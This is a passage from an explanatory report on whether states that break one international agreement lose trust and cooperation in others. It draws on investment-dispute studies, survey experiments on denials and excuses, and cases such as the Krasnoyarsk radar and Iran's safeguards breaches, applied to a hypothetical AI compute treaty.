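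In their strictest test, Aisbett and colleagues compared investors in the same country in the same year, which removes anything that affected all foreigners there equally. The additional loss among treaty partners shrank to about 31 percent and became less statistically certain. The result still points to distrust, but only among investors who had relied on the government's promise. Those who had never had a promise carried on investing.

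Schmidt found a similar split between members and non-members when states left treaties. The investment data also suggest something his could not, that investors learn from how a host treats others. Treaties that came into force after the first claim against a host brought no extra investment, even though the new partner's investors usually had nothing to do with the earlier dispute. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of Downs and Jones's view, in which a state has a separate reputation with each partner, but it fits their claim that reputations form within fields. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the effect was no longer statistically significant in the strictest test when Aisbett and colleagues left out former communist countries.

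New agreements can also become rarer because the accused state itself is less willing to sign them. Aisbett and colleagues cite earlier work by Lauge Skovgaard Poulsen and Emma Aisbett, which found that governments become much less likely to sign investment treaties after an investor brings a claim against them. These governments may have learned that the treaties are riskier than they thought. A fall in new alliances could likewise reflect either the state's own reluctance or that of its potential partners.

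Being sued is weak evidence of a violation. According to Burzo, in *The Effects of International Investment Arbitrations on Foreign Direct Investment Flows*, investors win 29 percent of cases and governments 36 percent, while 32 percent are settled or dropped. Burzo finds that settlements are associated with more foreign investment, perhaps because they show that a government will deal with complaints. India's share of the world's foreign investment, for example, more than tripled between 2003 and 2017, and ten of the twelve concluded cases against it were settled or dropped. By contrast, investors won nine of the 21 concluded cases against Mexico, and only four were settled or dropped. Mexico's share still rose from 1.2 percent in 1997 to 2 percent in 2012, which suggests that a large and growing market can make up for a poor record.

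Newer research suggests that the penalty has shrunk. Kerner and Pelc (2022), in *Do Investor–State Disputes (Still) Harm FDI?*, examined 812 disputes since 1987 and found harm to investment only when the investor alleged direct expropriation, the open seizure of its property by the government. Even that harm is smaller than it used to be. They explain that investors now learn less from the average claim because claims have multiplied, more of them concern vaguer duties such as "fair and equitable treatment", and fewer succeed. Lavdari and Lavdari (2024), in *Effects of Investor-State Dispute Settlements (ISDS) on Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) Flows*, still find an immediate fall in investment across more than 100 countries between 2000 and 2020, which they attribute to uncertainty. An average over all disputes can hide differences between serious cases, such as the seizure of an oil field,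 and minor ones, such as a disagreement over a permit.

A hidden data centre far above an agreed limit is closer to the oil field. But if the violator disputed the inspectors' evidence and no tribunal ruled on it, other governments would have only an accusation to judge by, like investors who read that somebody has filed a claim.

### From environmental treaties to lending

Investment disputes and later investment belong to the same field, and lending and trade are closely related. In *Noneconomic Engagement and International Exchange*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) studied two fields that are further apart. They asked whether countries that cooperate on the environment also find it easier to borrow from each other.

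Their theory gives two reasons why they might, one of which is patience. Suppose an environmental treaty costs a country $5 billion now and brings it $1 billion a year from next year onwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, those benefits are worth $9 billion today, so a patient government joins. At 0.6, they are worth only $1.5 billion, so an impatient government stays out. Lenders who see a country join can infer that it cares about the future, and so about its access to later loans. This is Guzman's argument for a general reputation, applied to joining a treaty instead of breaking one.

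The other reason is that a default might damage the country's environmental relationships, which correspond to the government's relationship with workers in Cole and Kehoe's model. A government with more environmental cooperation to lose has more reason to repay, and lenders who understood this would lend to it more readily.

Rose and Spiegel tested the theory with data on the environmental treaties that pairs of countries shared and the assets they held in each other. Their results support the idea that environmental cooperation makes lending easier.

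Perhaps, though, some countries are cooperative everywhere and would borrow just as easily without the treaties. Rose and Spiegel build much of this possibility into their model, in which patience makes a country both join treaties and repay debts. If lenders judge a country's patience by its treaties, a broken treaty could make them reconsider. But if they already know about it from the country's budgets and politics, patience explains both the treaties and the loans, and lenders would learn little from a broken treaty.

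Data on pairs of countries can help with part of this problem. If a country is equally cooperative with everyone, its cooperativeness can't explain why it holds more assets in the countries with which it shares more treaties. Long-standing good relations between two countries still could, because friendly governments may sign more environmental treaties with each other and also place fewer restrictions on each other's investors.

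The data also come from a single cross-section, which compares different pairs at one time, so they can't show whether lending fell after a country broke an environmental promise or whether a default led anyone to withdraw from environmental cooperation. They can't separate distrust from coercion either, because the threat in the model works equally well whether partners withdraw out of distrust or to punish. A direct test would need to follow lending before and after a breach that had nothing to do with money. Schmidt's work on treaty exits comes closer to such a test, but it counts ratifications rather than loans.

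## How do people judge a violator, and can it talk its way out?

Unlike records of trade, loans and treaties, survey experiments can show what would have happened if a violator had kept its word, at least for opinions. Researchers invent a violation, randomly choose who reads about it, and compare the two groups' answers. A recession or a change of government can't explain the difference, because both groups live through the same events. But respondents are judging an imaginary case, and no treaty depends on their answers.

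### Prisoners, monuments and tariffs

In late 2016 a political scientist tested whether breaking one treaty hurts a state's credibility in others, using matching surveys of 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans, and published the results in 2019. The Americans read that South Korea had promised the United States, in a security treaty, not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that independent monitors had found South Korea keeping the promise, while others read that it had broken the promise by mistreating captured North Korean commandos. Both groups then read that the two countries were considering a new treaty to protect historical artifacts and monuments in wartime, and estimated how likely South Korea was to keep it.

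The violation lowered expected compliance by 23.3 percentage points, a large change for one report about a close ally. By coincidence, the fall in the earlier example of reliable and unreliable states was about the same, at 0.23.

Two more groups of Americans read about the violation but judged other treaties. One judged a new agreement on prisoners, and the other an agreement against tariffs on some American exports. Expected compliance was 4.7 points higher for the artifact treaty than for the prisoner treaty, and another 10.0 points higher for the tariff treaty. Distrust seems to fade with distance from the original violation, like the ripples on a lake in Guzman's comparison.

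The spread of distrust to trade is harder to measure, because only the artifact treaty had a comparison group that had read about compliance. The other losses in this table rest on the assumption that, without a violation, Americans would have trusted South Korea equally on all three subjects.

| New treaty | Expected compliance after the violation, compared with the artifact treaty | Loss caused by the violation |
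|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | 4.7 points lower | 28.0 points, if baselines are equal |
| Wartime artifacts | – | 23.3 points, measured |
| Tariffs | 10.0 points higher | 13.3 points, if baselines are equal |

On that assumption, the violation cost South Korea 13 points of trust on tariffs, a little over half of the 23 it lost on monuments. But if Americans had always trusted South Korea 10 points more on tariffs than on monuments, the violation would have cost it the full 23 points on tariffs too. If they had always trusted it 13 points less on tariffs, the violation would have cost it nothing there. Either is conceivable. Americans might have trusted it more on tariffs because tariffs are easy to detect, which makes cheating less attractive, or less because governments raise tariffs far more often than they wreck monuments.

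The researcher tried to address this by asking people to explain their answers. Americans who judged a treaty in a more distant field tended to write that it was a separate matter, not that it was easier to keep. This is some evidence that distrust really fades, but people are not always good at explaining their own judgments. A group that read about compliance and then judged the tariff treaty would have provided much better evidence.

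The Americans in this story were also the injured party, since South Korea had made its promise to them. The experiment therefore concerns how distrust spreads from one field to another within a single relationship. It can't show whether the neighbour in the AI example, which had no part in the broken treaty, would react the same way.

### Fear of a loss that may not come

The South Koreans read the same story about their own country and estimated what Americans would think. These estimates are second-order beliefs, while the Americans' own answers are first-order beliefs. The South Koreans' estimate of the compliance Americans would expect was 12.6 points lower because of the violation. One of them wrote, "We already lost their trust." They thought Americans would be 5.9 points more trusting about artifacts than about prisoners. They expected a difference of only 1.7 points between artifacts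 and tariffs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The researcher suggests that citizens of a violator may fear a wider loss of trust than their country will suffer. The evidence for this is firmer on how far the damage spreads than on its size. South Koreans expected nearly all of the damage to carry over from artifacts to trade, while the Americans' answers imply that only about half of it did. But with equal baselines, South Koreans expected a loss of about 11 points on tariffs, slightly less than the 13 points inferred for Americans. The researcher warns against comparing such figures, since translation alone may raise or lower the answers.

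Mistaken fears could still restrain a government, because it decides whether to cheat before anyone has reacted. In the example of the trade agreement worth $10 billion a year, partners withdraw half a percent of their cooperation for each point of trust they lose. If the neighbour's trust would fall by 13 points, a violation would cost about $650 million in the first year. A government that expected a 23-point fall would expect to lose $1.15 billion, so it would turn down a violation worth $900 million that would have paid off, at least in that year. Voters with the same fear may also punish a leader for risking the country's reputation.

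Leaders may make this error too. The political scientist Shiping Tang described a "cult of reputation" among leaders who worry constantly about what others infer from their past conduct but infer little from the conduct of others. He was writing about resolve, but the same habit could make a government overestimate how much breaking a treaty would hurt its reputation.

Building an AI treaty on this fear would be risky. Every state that breaks an agreement and keeps its trading partners gives other governments a reason to worry less. South Korea also depends on American military protection, so its citizens have more reason than a great power's to care what Americans think. Finally, voters can't object to a hidden data centre until somebody finds it.

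### Broken promises and trade

Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China in November 2020. Respondents considered a new trade agreement with a country that had a history of keeping its trade promises, a history of not keeping them, or no stated history. The partner was an ally, an adversary, an unnamed country, or the other country surveyed (China for respondents in the United States, and vice versa). In every version, the partner had pledged to honour the new agreement.

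Among Americans, a history of broken promises cut support for the agreement by about 30 percent compared with no stated history. A history of kept promises raised support by much less. This imbalance also appeared among Chinese respondents, but it was smaller. Perceived trustworthiness accounted for roughly 60 percent of the difference in support between reliable and unreliable partners among Americans, and 40 percent among Chinese respondents. Those shares are uncertain because people rated the partner's trustworthiness after deciding whether to support the agreement, and may have been justifying their choice.

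This part of the study concerns trade promises and a trade agreement, so it doesn't test spillover. To test spillover, Schweinberger asked respondents to choose between two proposed trade agreements. The partners differed in several ways at once, including how well they had kept promises in five fields. If an attribute made no difference, respondents would choose agreements with that attribute 50 percent of the time.

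| Field of the partner's past promises | Americans: chosen if unreliable / reliable | Chinese: chosen if unreliable / reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 44% / 58% | 38% / 63% |
| Military affairs | 45% / 55% | 45% / 56% |
| Human rights | 45% / 54% | 45% / 56% |
| Environment and culture | No significant effect | Significant but smaller effects |

For Americans, a partner's military record mattered about 70 percent as much as its trade record, and for Chinese respondents a little under half as much. This is better evidence of spillover than the tariff result from 2016 because everyone was judging the same kind of agreement, so the result can't be explained by people trusting countries more on some subjects than on others. It also tests the kind of spillover that matters most in the AI example, from a broken security promise to a trade agreement.

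The results fit only part of what Downs and Jones predicted. They expected violations of security agreements to have wider consequences than violations of environmental ones, and among Americans they did. But they also expected the damage from human rights violations not to spread to other kinds of agreements, and in these results those violations did as much damage as military ones.

Schweinberger's design probably exaggerates spillover, because respondents who see a partner's military record beside its trade record will tend to use both, whereas a trade official might never look up the military one. Respondents also had to choose between two agreements, so their answers show which partner they prefer, not whether they would refuse to deal with an unreliable one.

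Respondents may have feared an unreliable military power as well as doubted its word. An experiment with 1,515 Americans in May 2024 separated the two. Everyone read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and half also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. For China, reading this reduced by 18 percentage points the share of people who thought they would believe its future commitments. For Japan, the drop was 5 points, just short of statistical significance. The build-up was the same with or without the broken promise, so the results support Blandford's claim that a violation does harm beyond the alarm that weapons cause.

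But the same people were about as willing as before to work with the Chinese or Japanese government. In the cost formula, Δ*p*, the fall in expected compliance, was substantial, but *k*, the share of cooperation that partners withhold in response, may have been close to zero. An experiment that measures only trust can therefore overstate the harm a violation does to the violator.

### Friends, enemies and reprisals

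China's larger loss in the 2024 experiment fits Mercer's theory that people blame a rival's bad conduct on its character and a friend's on circumstances. Schweinberger found less evidence of this. When told nothing about past conduct, Americans preferred an agreement with an ally to one with China by about half a point on a seven-point scale. After they read about broken promises, the gap was still about half a point but no longer statistically significant. Broken promises therefore seem to have hurt ally and rival about equally.

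In *Threat perception, reciprocity, and Foreign-Policy preferences*, Nicoli, Burgoon and Cali studied reactions to a wider range of conduct, surveying representative samples in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in April 2025. Respondents read about another country's domestic politics, defence posture and trade behaviour, then chose among trade, industrial and military responses. In the preliminary results, support for punitive measures was higher when the other country had imposed restrictions of its own. Existing feelings of friendship or enmity also had a large effect, larger than such attitudes usually have in experiments of this kind.

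This is mostly evidence about reprisals. People wanted to answer restrictions with restrictions, which doesn't require any view about whether the other country keeps its promises. The evidence suggests that citizens of the injured power would support a strong response to a hidden data centre. The neighbour has suffered no restriction, so its citizens have less reason to want a strong response, unless they already dislike the violator.

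People might still want to discourage imitators. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, ran experiments in seven real situations. Three concerned sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine, as seen from Hungary, Sweden and Finland. Two concerned Turkey's blocking of Swedish and Finnish membership of NATO, and two concerned British and Swiss attempts to get better access to the European Union's market. People became less willing to compromise when Walter pointed out that giving way might encourage more such behaviour, and more willing when she pointed out how a harsh response would hurt their own country. When she mentioned both, the effects were weaker, but concern about encouraging others usually outweighed concern about the harm.

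Voters in a neighbouring state might therefore support dropping a trade agreement to punish the violator for breaking a different treaty, even if they expected it to honour the trade agreement. Walter also found effects only among people who saw the other state's conduct as uncooperative, so an accused government has a strong reason to dispute what it did.

### Denials and excuses

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested three ways of disputing an accusation on about 2,800 Americans. Respondents read news reports, set five years in the future, that an unnamed country might have invaded its neighbour or imprisoned members of opposition groups. The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of these replies:

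- A denial disputed the facts. In the invasion story, the government blamed separatists in the neighbouring country.
- A "validity challenge" admitted the act but attacked the law, for instance by calling limits on military force obsolete.
- An "applicability challenge" admitted the act but claimed that the rule did not apply, for instance because the neighbour harboured terrorists.

Respondents then rated four punishments: public condemnation, economic penalties, expulsion from an international body, and material support for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one index of support for punishment. Compared with silence, a denial lowered the index by 0.16, or a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary). Claiming that the rule did not apply lowered it by 0.28, or about a third of a standard deviation. Attacking the law had no statistically significant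 effect.

These effects are modest. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the denial group will be more lenient than a random person from the silence group about 56 times in 100. For the excuse, the figure is about 60 in 100. But the excuse reduced punishment about one and a half times as much as a history of following international law, which Morse and Pratt also varied.

Denials made people less certain that the government had committed the violation, while excuses made them less outraged by it. Uncertainty also limits the damage to a reputation. In the earlier example, a neighbour that was sure of the violation lowered its estimate of future compliance by 0.23. A neighbour that saw a 90 percent chance of a violation and a 10 percent chance that the state had complied would lower its estimate by about 0.20. If it saw a 50 percent chance of each, the fall would be about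 0.10. A denial that leaves others this unsure could therefore reduce the violator's loss by more than half.

### What a rebuttal can undo

Some respondents also read a reply from a United Nations expert body. When the government had denied the invasion, the experts cited physical evidence and eyewitness testimony that it had taken place, which completely cancelled the denial's effect. When the government had made an excuse, the experts called its conduct a flagrant violation that terrorism did not justify. This raised support for punishment by only about 0.10, leaving nearly two-thirds of the excuse's effect in place.

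Reminding people that critics had accused the UN of bias did not significantly change how well the rebuttals worked. Morse and Pratt suggest two reasons why the experts did better against denials. Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or people may change their minds more easily about facts.

Under an AI treaty, inspectors could publish a photograph of an undeclared building full of chips, and anyone would understand it. But proving that those chips trained a model above the limit, rather than only running existing models, may require computer logs, power records and statistical estimates that few outsiders can assess. If the injured power learned of the site by spying, it may also withhold its best evidence to protect the source. The violator could then admit to the building and deny the training run. The experiment shows that a rebuttal works when a body outside the dispute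 says the evidence is clear. It is much weaker evidence that a rebuttal would work when people have to trust secret or highly technical findings.

Who presents the evidence also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, Morse and Pratt found no consistent difference between a UN expert body and the UN Security Council. They did not test a rebuttal from the accused country's main rival, which is what the neighbour would hear if the injured power published the findings alone. A two-party AI treaty would therefore benefit from inspectors who answer to neither party.

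Even good inspectors would have trouble with excuses. The violator might say that the run was a safety test, that the limit did not cover that type of model, or that it was responding to secret training by the other side. Each excuse combines a technical claim that outsiders can't check with a moral claim they may find reasonable. Since rebuttals undo so little of an excuse's effect, it seems better to prevent the excuse. The treaty could define which computation counts towards the limit, require advance notice of any exception, and name a body to rule on disputes.

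### Apologies

A violator can also admit what it did and promise to do better. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, studied this by asking 2,529 Americans to judge violations by a future US government. The government had handed someone over to a country that then tortured them, imposed tariffs that broke trade rules, or failed to destroy a chemical weapons stockpile as a treaty required.

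When the government gave no response, more than 60 percent of respondents thought it likely to break international law again. When it apologised or recommitted itself to the treaty, 45 percent did. Firing a low-level official and blaming him for the violation also helped, but less. When the government said that national interests came first, or that the international body had no authority to judge the United States, people thought further violations more likely. They also became more convinced that the government looked after its own citizens, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The results for chemical weapons were similar to those for torture and trade.

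A government may not want to give the reply that best protects its reputation for reliability. Americans with hawkish views gave a government less credit for obeying the law, so a leader who relies on such voters has less reason to apologise. Foreign governments also hear what a leader says at home, and defiance meant for voters could deepen distrust abroad. The experiment didn't include foreigners, who might demand more than words, since an apology for a secret training run would mean little if the violator kept the model.

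### Leaving openly instead of cheating

A government that wants to leave a treaty can often withdraw lawfully. The legal scholar Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that withdrawing should harm a state's reputation less than a breach would, and perhaps very little. The state could often have secretly stopped complying instead, so leaving openly suggests that it will also follow the rules of its next treaty.

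Helfer adds that the law protects a state that leaves. Unlike a breach, a lawful withdrawal gives the other parties no right to respond in kind, and a party that punishes the leaver may itself be violating the treaty. The remaining members also have a reason not to punish it, since they may want to leave some day themselves. Punishment from outside the treaty is possible but hard to organise. American law allows trade sanctions on countries that defy international whaling rules, including those that have left the whaling convention, but studies Helfer cites found that the United States had never imposed any.

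A state that leaves a treaty lawfully still loses its vote and its influence over how the treaty develops, and in Schmidt's data the other members then joined fewer new treaties with it. Helfer also expects a lawful exit to protect a state less when the stakes are very high. The Security Council, for example, can treat withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as itself a threat to peace. Governments could well see withdrawal from an AI treaty in the same way.

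Helfer's argument is legal and theoretical. An experiment could test it by telling some people that a state had left a treaty and others that it had cheated. If he is right, an easy exit clause would encourage some governments to leave instead of cheating, which would at least keep their promises in other fields believable. But a government that wants a head start gains little from an exit clause. If the treaty requires six months' notice, its rival has six months to prepare, whereas a hidden data centre gives no warning. A state also cannot clear its name by cheating first and then leaving, because withdrawal does not excuse earlier violations.

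### The leader or the country

A new leader might try to blame the violation on the old one. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested how well this works when the reputation at stake is for resolve. In August 2014 they told 1,804 Americans about a dispute between two imaginary countries, A and B. They varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether that had happened under its present leader or a previous one, and whether its leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little.

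People who read that A had stood firm gave it an 80 percent chance of standing firm again, compared with 35 percent among those who read that it had backed down. When A's leader had complete control, past conduct changed the estimate by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points, more than half as much, if a new one had taken over. When the leader had very little control, a change of leader reduced the effect by only about 16 points.

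Renshon and colleagues repeated the test in early 2015 with a detailed story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Iran's record changed estimates of its resolve by 34 points. The part due to the leader was smaller than in the earlier test, at 11 points for a powerful leader and 5 for a weak one. Perhaps people with firm views about a country pay less attention to who is running it.

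If reliability works like resolve, replacing the leader who approved the hidden data centre would repair some of the damage, but successors would inherit most of it. That would make the short time horizons Brewster describes more harmful. A new leader should repair more of the damage in a state where one person decides everything, which fits Schmidt's explanation of why France recovered after de Gaulle.

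These findings about resolve may not apply to reliability, though. People may attribute a country's firmness in a crisis to its national character, but a secret violation to the judgment of the few people who knew about it. "The country" in these experiments also covers everything that outlasts a leader, including parties, armies and constitutions. A government that replaced the officials in charge of its AI programme and opened its archives to inspectors might regain more trust than one that only changed its president.

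A leader's personal reputation seems to carry over easily from one field to another. Goldfien and colleagues asked people how likely various leaders were to stand firm in an international crisis. Violently suppressing protests at home raised expectations about as much as having fought in an earlier crisis, although a follow-up experiment found no single domestic choice as informative. Even bargaining hard over health care had some effect. Their explanation is that leaders are less likely to posture for foreigners when a domestic decision matters greatly to them.

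### Citizens and officials

Most of these experiments surveyed ordinary citizens, but officials negotiate treaties. Morse and Pratt repeated their 2025 experiment with people who work on foreign policy and defence. They messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users, and 285 who said they had worked for a government completed the survey. Most held middle-ranking posts, a third were more senior or specialised, and 56 percent were American.

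The officials reacted much as the public had. Excuses lowered their support for punishment, and denials seemed to do the same. A UN rebuttal cancelled the effect of denials but not of excuses. The effects were somewhat larger than among the public, but the difference was not statistically significant. Morse and Pratt note that this agrees with a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found that elites and ordinary citizens usually respond to experiments in similar ways.

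They also found signs that officials from different countries respond to different defenses. Among officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, the claim that the rule did not apply lowered support for punishment by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. It had no significant effect on officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria, who responded to denials instead. With so few respondents, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a violator could give each group the defense it finds persuasive, and the injured power would struggle to assemble a broad coalition.

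Only about 2 percent of the people Morse and Pratt contacted took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in international law. The researchers also did not seek out officials from China or Russia, whose reactions could matter a great deal to an AI treaty. The best reason to take the results seriously is that two very different groups gave similar answers.

That similarity is in how people react to a short story, so we can't infer from it how a ministry would decide. A trade official in the neighbouring country would have the violator's whole record on file, advice from intelligence agencies, and exporters asking for the agreement. The official would weigh one report of a hidden data centre against all of that, whereas people taking a survey know almost nothing else about the case. The percentages in these experiments are therefore better evidence of which violations and excuses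 matter most than of how much cooperation a violator would lose.

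## What happened to states that broke major agreements?

How governments react to a violator they know well, and often can't do without, is easiest to follow in a few well-documented cases.

| State | Agreement | What the state did | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Built a radar in a forbidden place | 1983, during construction |
| Soviet Union | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ran a secret weapons programme | Suspicions from 1979, a defector's account in 1989 |
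| Iran | Nuclear safeguards agreement, 1974 | Hid nuclear material and sites | From 2002, with formal findings in 2005 and 2025 |
| United States | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Left openly | 2018, at once |
| United States | Trade agreements with Canada, Mexico and South Korea | Imposed new tariffs | 2025, at once |
| China | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982 | Rejected a binding award | 2016, at once |
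| China | Trade deal with the United States, 2020 | Bought far less than it had promised | 2020–21, from monthly trade figures |

Some of these states broke binding treaties in secret. The United States left the Iran deal openly, and lawyers disagree about whether leaving broke any obligation, because the deal was a political arrangement, not a treaty.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Radars that warn of an attack had to stand on a country's edge and face outwards, because a radar in the interior could also guide interceptors. In 1983 the Americans spotted a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern Soviet border.

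In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon retells two former Soviet experts' account of why their government chose that site for its radar. The legal sites in the far north had terrible weather and nothing to support construction, so building inland was cheaper. Officials would say that the radar tracked objects in space. American hardliners took the radar as evidence that Moscow wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. A violation can therefore frighten a rival more than the reasons for it justify, especially when the violator lies about those reasons. Krepon suspects that Russia relied on a similar cover story when it later breached the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles.

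In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret paper of early 1987 that the US State Department later published, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating several agreements, including the ABM Treaty. He called this pattern the "primary reason" for his decision in May 1986 to stop observing the limits in the two SALT agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. This retaliation did the Soviet Union little harm. One agreement had already expired, and the other, which the Senate had never ratified, would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. Reagan also promised that, unless the threat changed significantly, the United States would not deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union did.

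The directive also shows distrust. It told officials to work out how the Soviets might cheat on each proposed treaty and to press for strict verification. In December 1987, with the radar still standing, the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which allowed each to send inspectors to the other's missile bases. So Washington was willing to sign a major arms treaty with a government it was accusing of cheating on another, provided it could check compliance. The radar was only one reason it wanted inspectors, since the Soviets had also been encrypting the signals from their missile tests.

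The United States took a harder line on the next treaty, START, which was to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that no such agreement was possible while the radar existed. The Soviets had to demolish the station, not just stop building it. This penalty looks like coercion because it would end as soon as the Soviets gave way, but it was confined to arms control. It also tested whether the Soviets could be trusted, because demolishing an expensive radar is better evidence of a government's intentions than another promise.

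The United States could have gone further and declared a material breach, the legal step towards ending the ABM Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the United States had no banned project it wanted to start, while the Soviets could build a nationwide missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The Pentagon and the CIA replied that the Soviets shouldn't profit from breaking the law. Reagan put off the decision and ordered a study of possible responses.

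The Soviet Union at first offered to dismantle the radar in exchange for American concessions. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to remove it, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The two countries signed START in July 1991. The radar may have delayed that treaty, but nobody can say by how long, because the two sides were also deadlocked over Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile defence.

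The United States and the Soviet Union continued to trade grain. On 28 July 1983, in the year the Americans found the radar, the two governments agreed that the Soviet Union would buy at least 9 million tons of American grain a year for five years, up from a minimum of 6 million (Reagan Library, 1983). The negotiators may have settled this before they heard about the radar, but Washington kept to the agreement through years of public accusations. When the Soviets wanted extra grain that winter, a drought in the United States made traders doubt that they would get it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S.-Soviet grain talks*.

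The United States had restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, though it lifted the restrictions the next year after American farmers complained. It did nothing similar over the radar, which suggests there was no linkage penalty in the grain trade. The grain deal is weaker evidence about distrust, because a seller that is paid for each shipment doesn't need much faith in its customer.

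### The secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. An earlier British draft had included inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators took them out. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Moscow decided at the end of 1971 to expand its programme massively, a few months before it signed the convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, including factories that could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

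A 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious, and the United States began publicly accusing the Soviet Union in 1984. Strong evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a government deciding in 1975 would have given a penalty in 1989 less than a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, and few Soviet leaders of 1975 were still in office to face it.

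Pasechnik's revelations did not stop the two superpowers from making agreements. President George H.W. Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December and did not mention the programme, "for political reasons", according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* with the journalist David Hoffman. Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that the American and British ambassadors in Moscow protested privately on 14 May 1990. Three days later, the US secretary of state, James Baker, handed Shevardnadze a paper on the subject during a sightseeing drive, with only interpreters in the car with them.

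On 1 June, 18 days after the protest, Bush and Gorbachev signed several agreements at the White House, including a deal to destroy most of their chemical weapons, tighter inspection of nuclear tests, joint atomic energy research and a commercial agreement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). Their ministers signed others on civil aviation, maritime boundaries and grain. The grain agreement raised the Soviet minimum again, to 10 million tons, according to a fact sheet from the same library. Bush brought up the biological weapons privately at Camp David the next day.

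The chemical weapons agreement is the most striking because its subject was closest to the violation. Bush signed it while his government believed that Moscow was lying about biological weapons, though the agreement never came into force. In August, Shevardnadze formally replied to Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

Western experts visited some of the Soviet biological weapons sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Bush still signed START at the end of that period.

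After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed, and Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories. Talks on how to arrange the visits had failed by 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed, and the United States still questioned in its reports whether Russia was complying. Distrust over biological weapons had lasted for more than twenty years. Yet the United States and the European Union also paid to convert many of the civilian sites to peaceful work, and this gave them access they had not gained through years of protests.

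Washington and London had reasons to avoid a public quarrel. Gorbachev was losing his grip on power, and they needed him for German reunification and nuclear arms cuts. But because they kept their evidence private, other governments had heard only allegations and could hardly reconsider their own dealings with Moscow on that basis. The case is therefore poor evidence of how other states react to a proven violation. It does show that the injured state, which often holds the best evidence, may have reasons not to publish it. In the AI example, the neighbour would then never learn about the hidden data centre.

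### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Iran to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. After outsiders exposed secret sites, the agency's board found Iran in breach in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. A 2015 deal suspended most of the sanctions in return for limits on enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or, if enriched further, bombs.

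The IAEA's board made a second finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), says Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had been part of an organised secret programme until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of the sites until 2018, then moved it to an unknown location. It had also cleaned up locations before inspectors could examine them and had never credibly explained the uranium particles the inspectors found. The board had passed five earlier resolutions since 2020 asking Iran to cooperate.

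Even so, only 19 of the 35 board members voted for the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained. Governments had the same inspectors' reports but divided largely along political lines, as Mercer's theory about friends and adversaries would predict. Some of the abstaining governments may have accepted the facts but feared what a finding would be used to justify. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites later that month.

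In August Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure in the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions, whereas a veto usually blocks them. Mishra (2025) reports that on 19 September only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The sanctions returned at the end of the month and the European Union restored its own, although China and Russia disputed the three countries' right to trigger the procedure, as bne IntelliNews reported in *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025).

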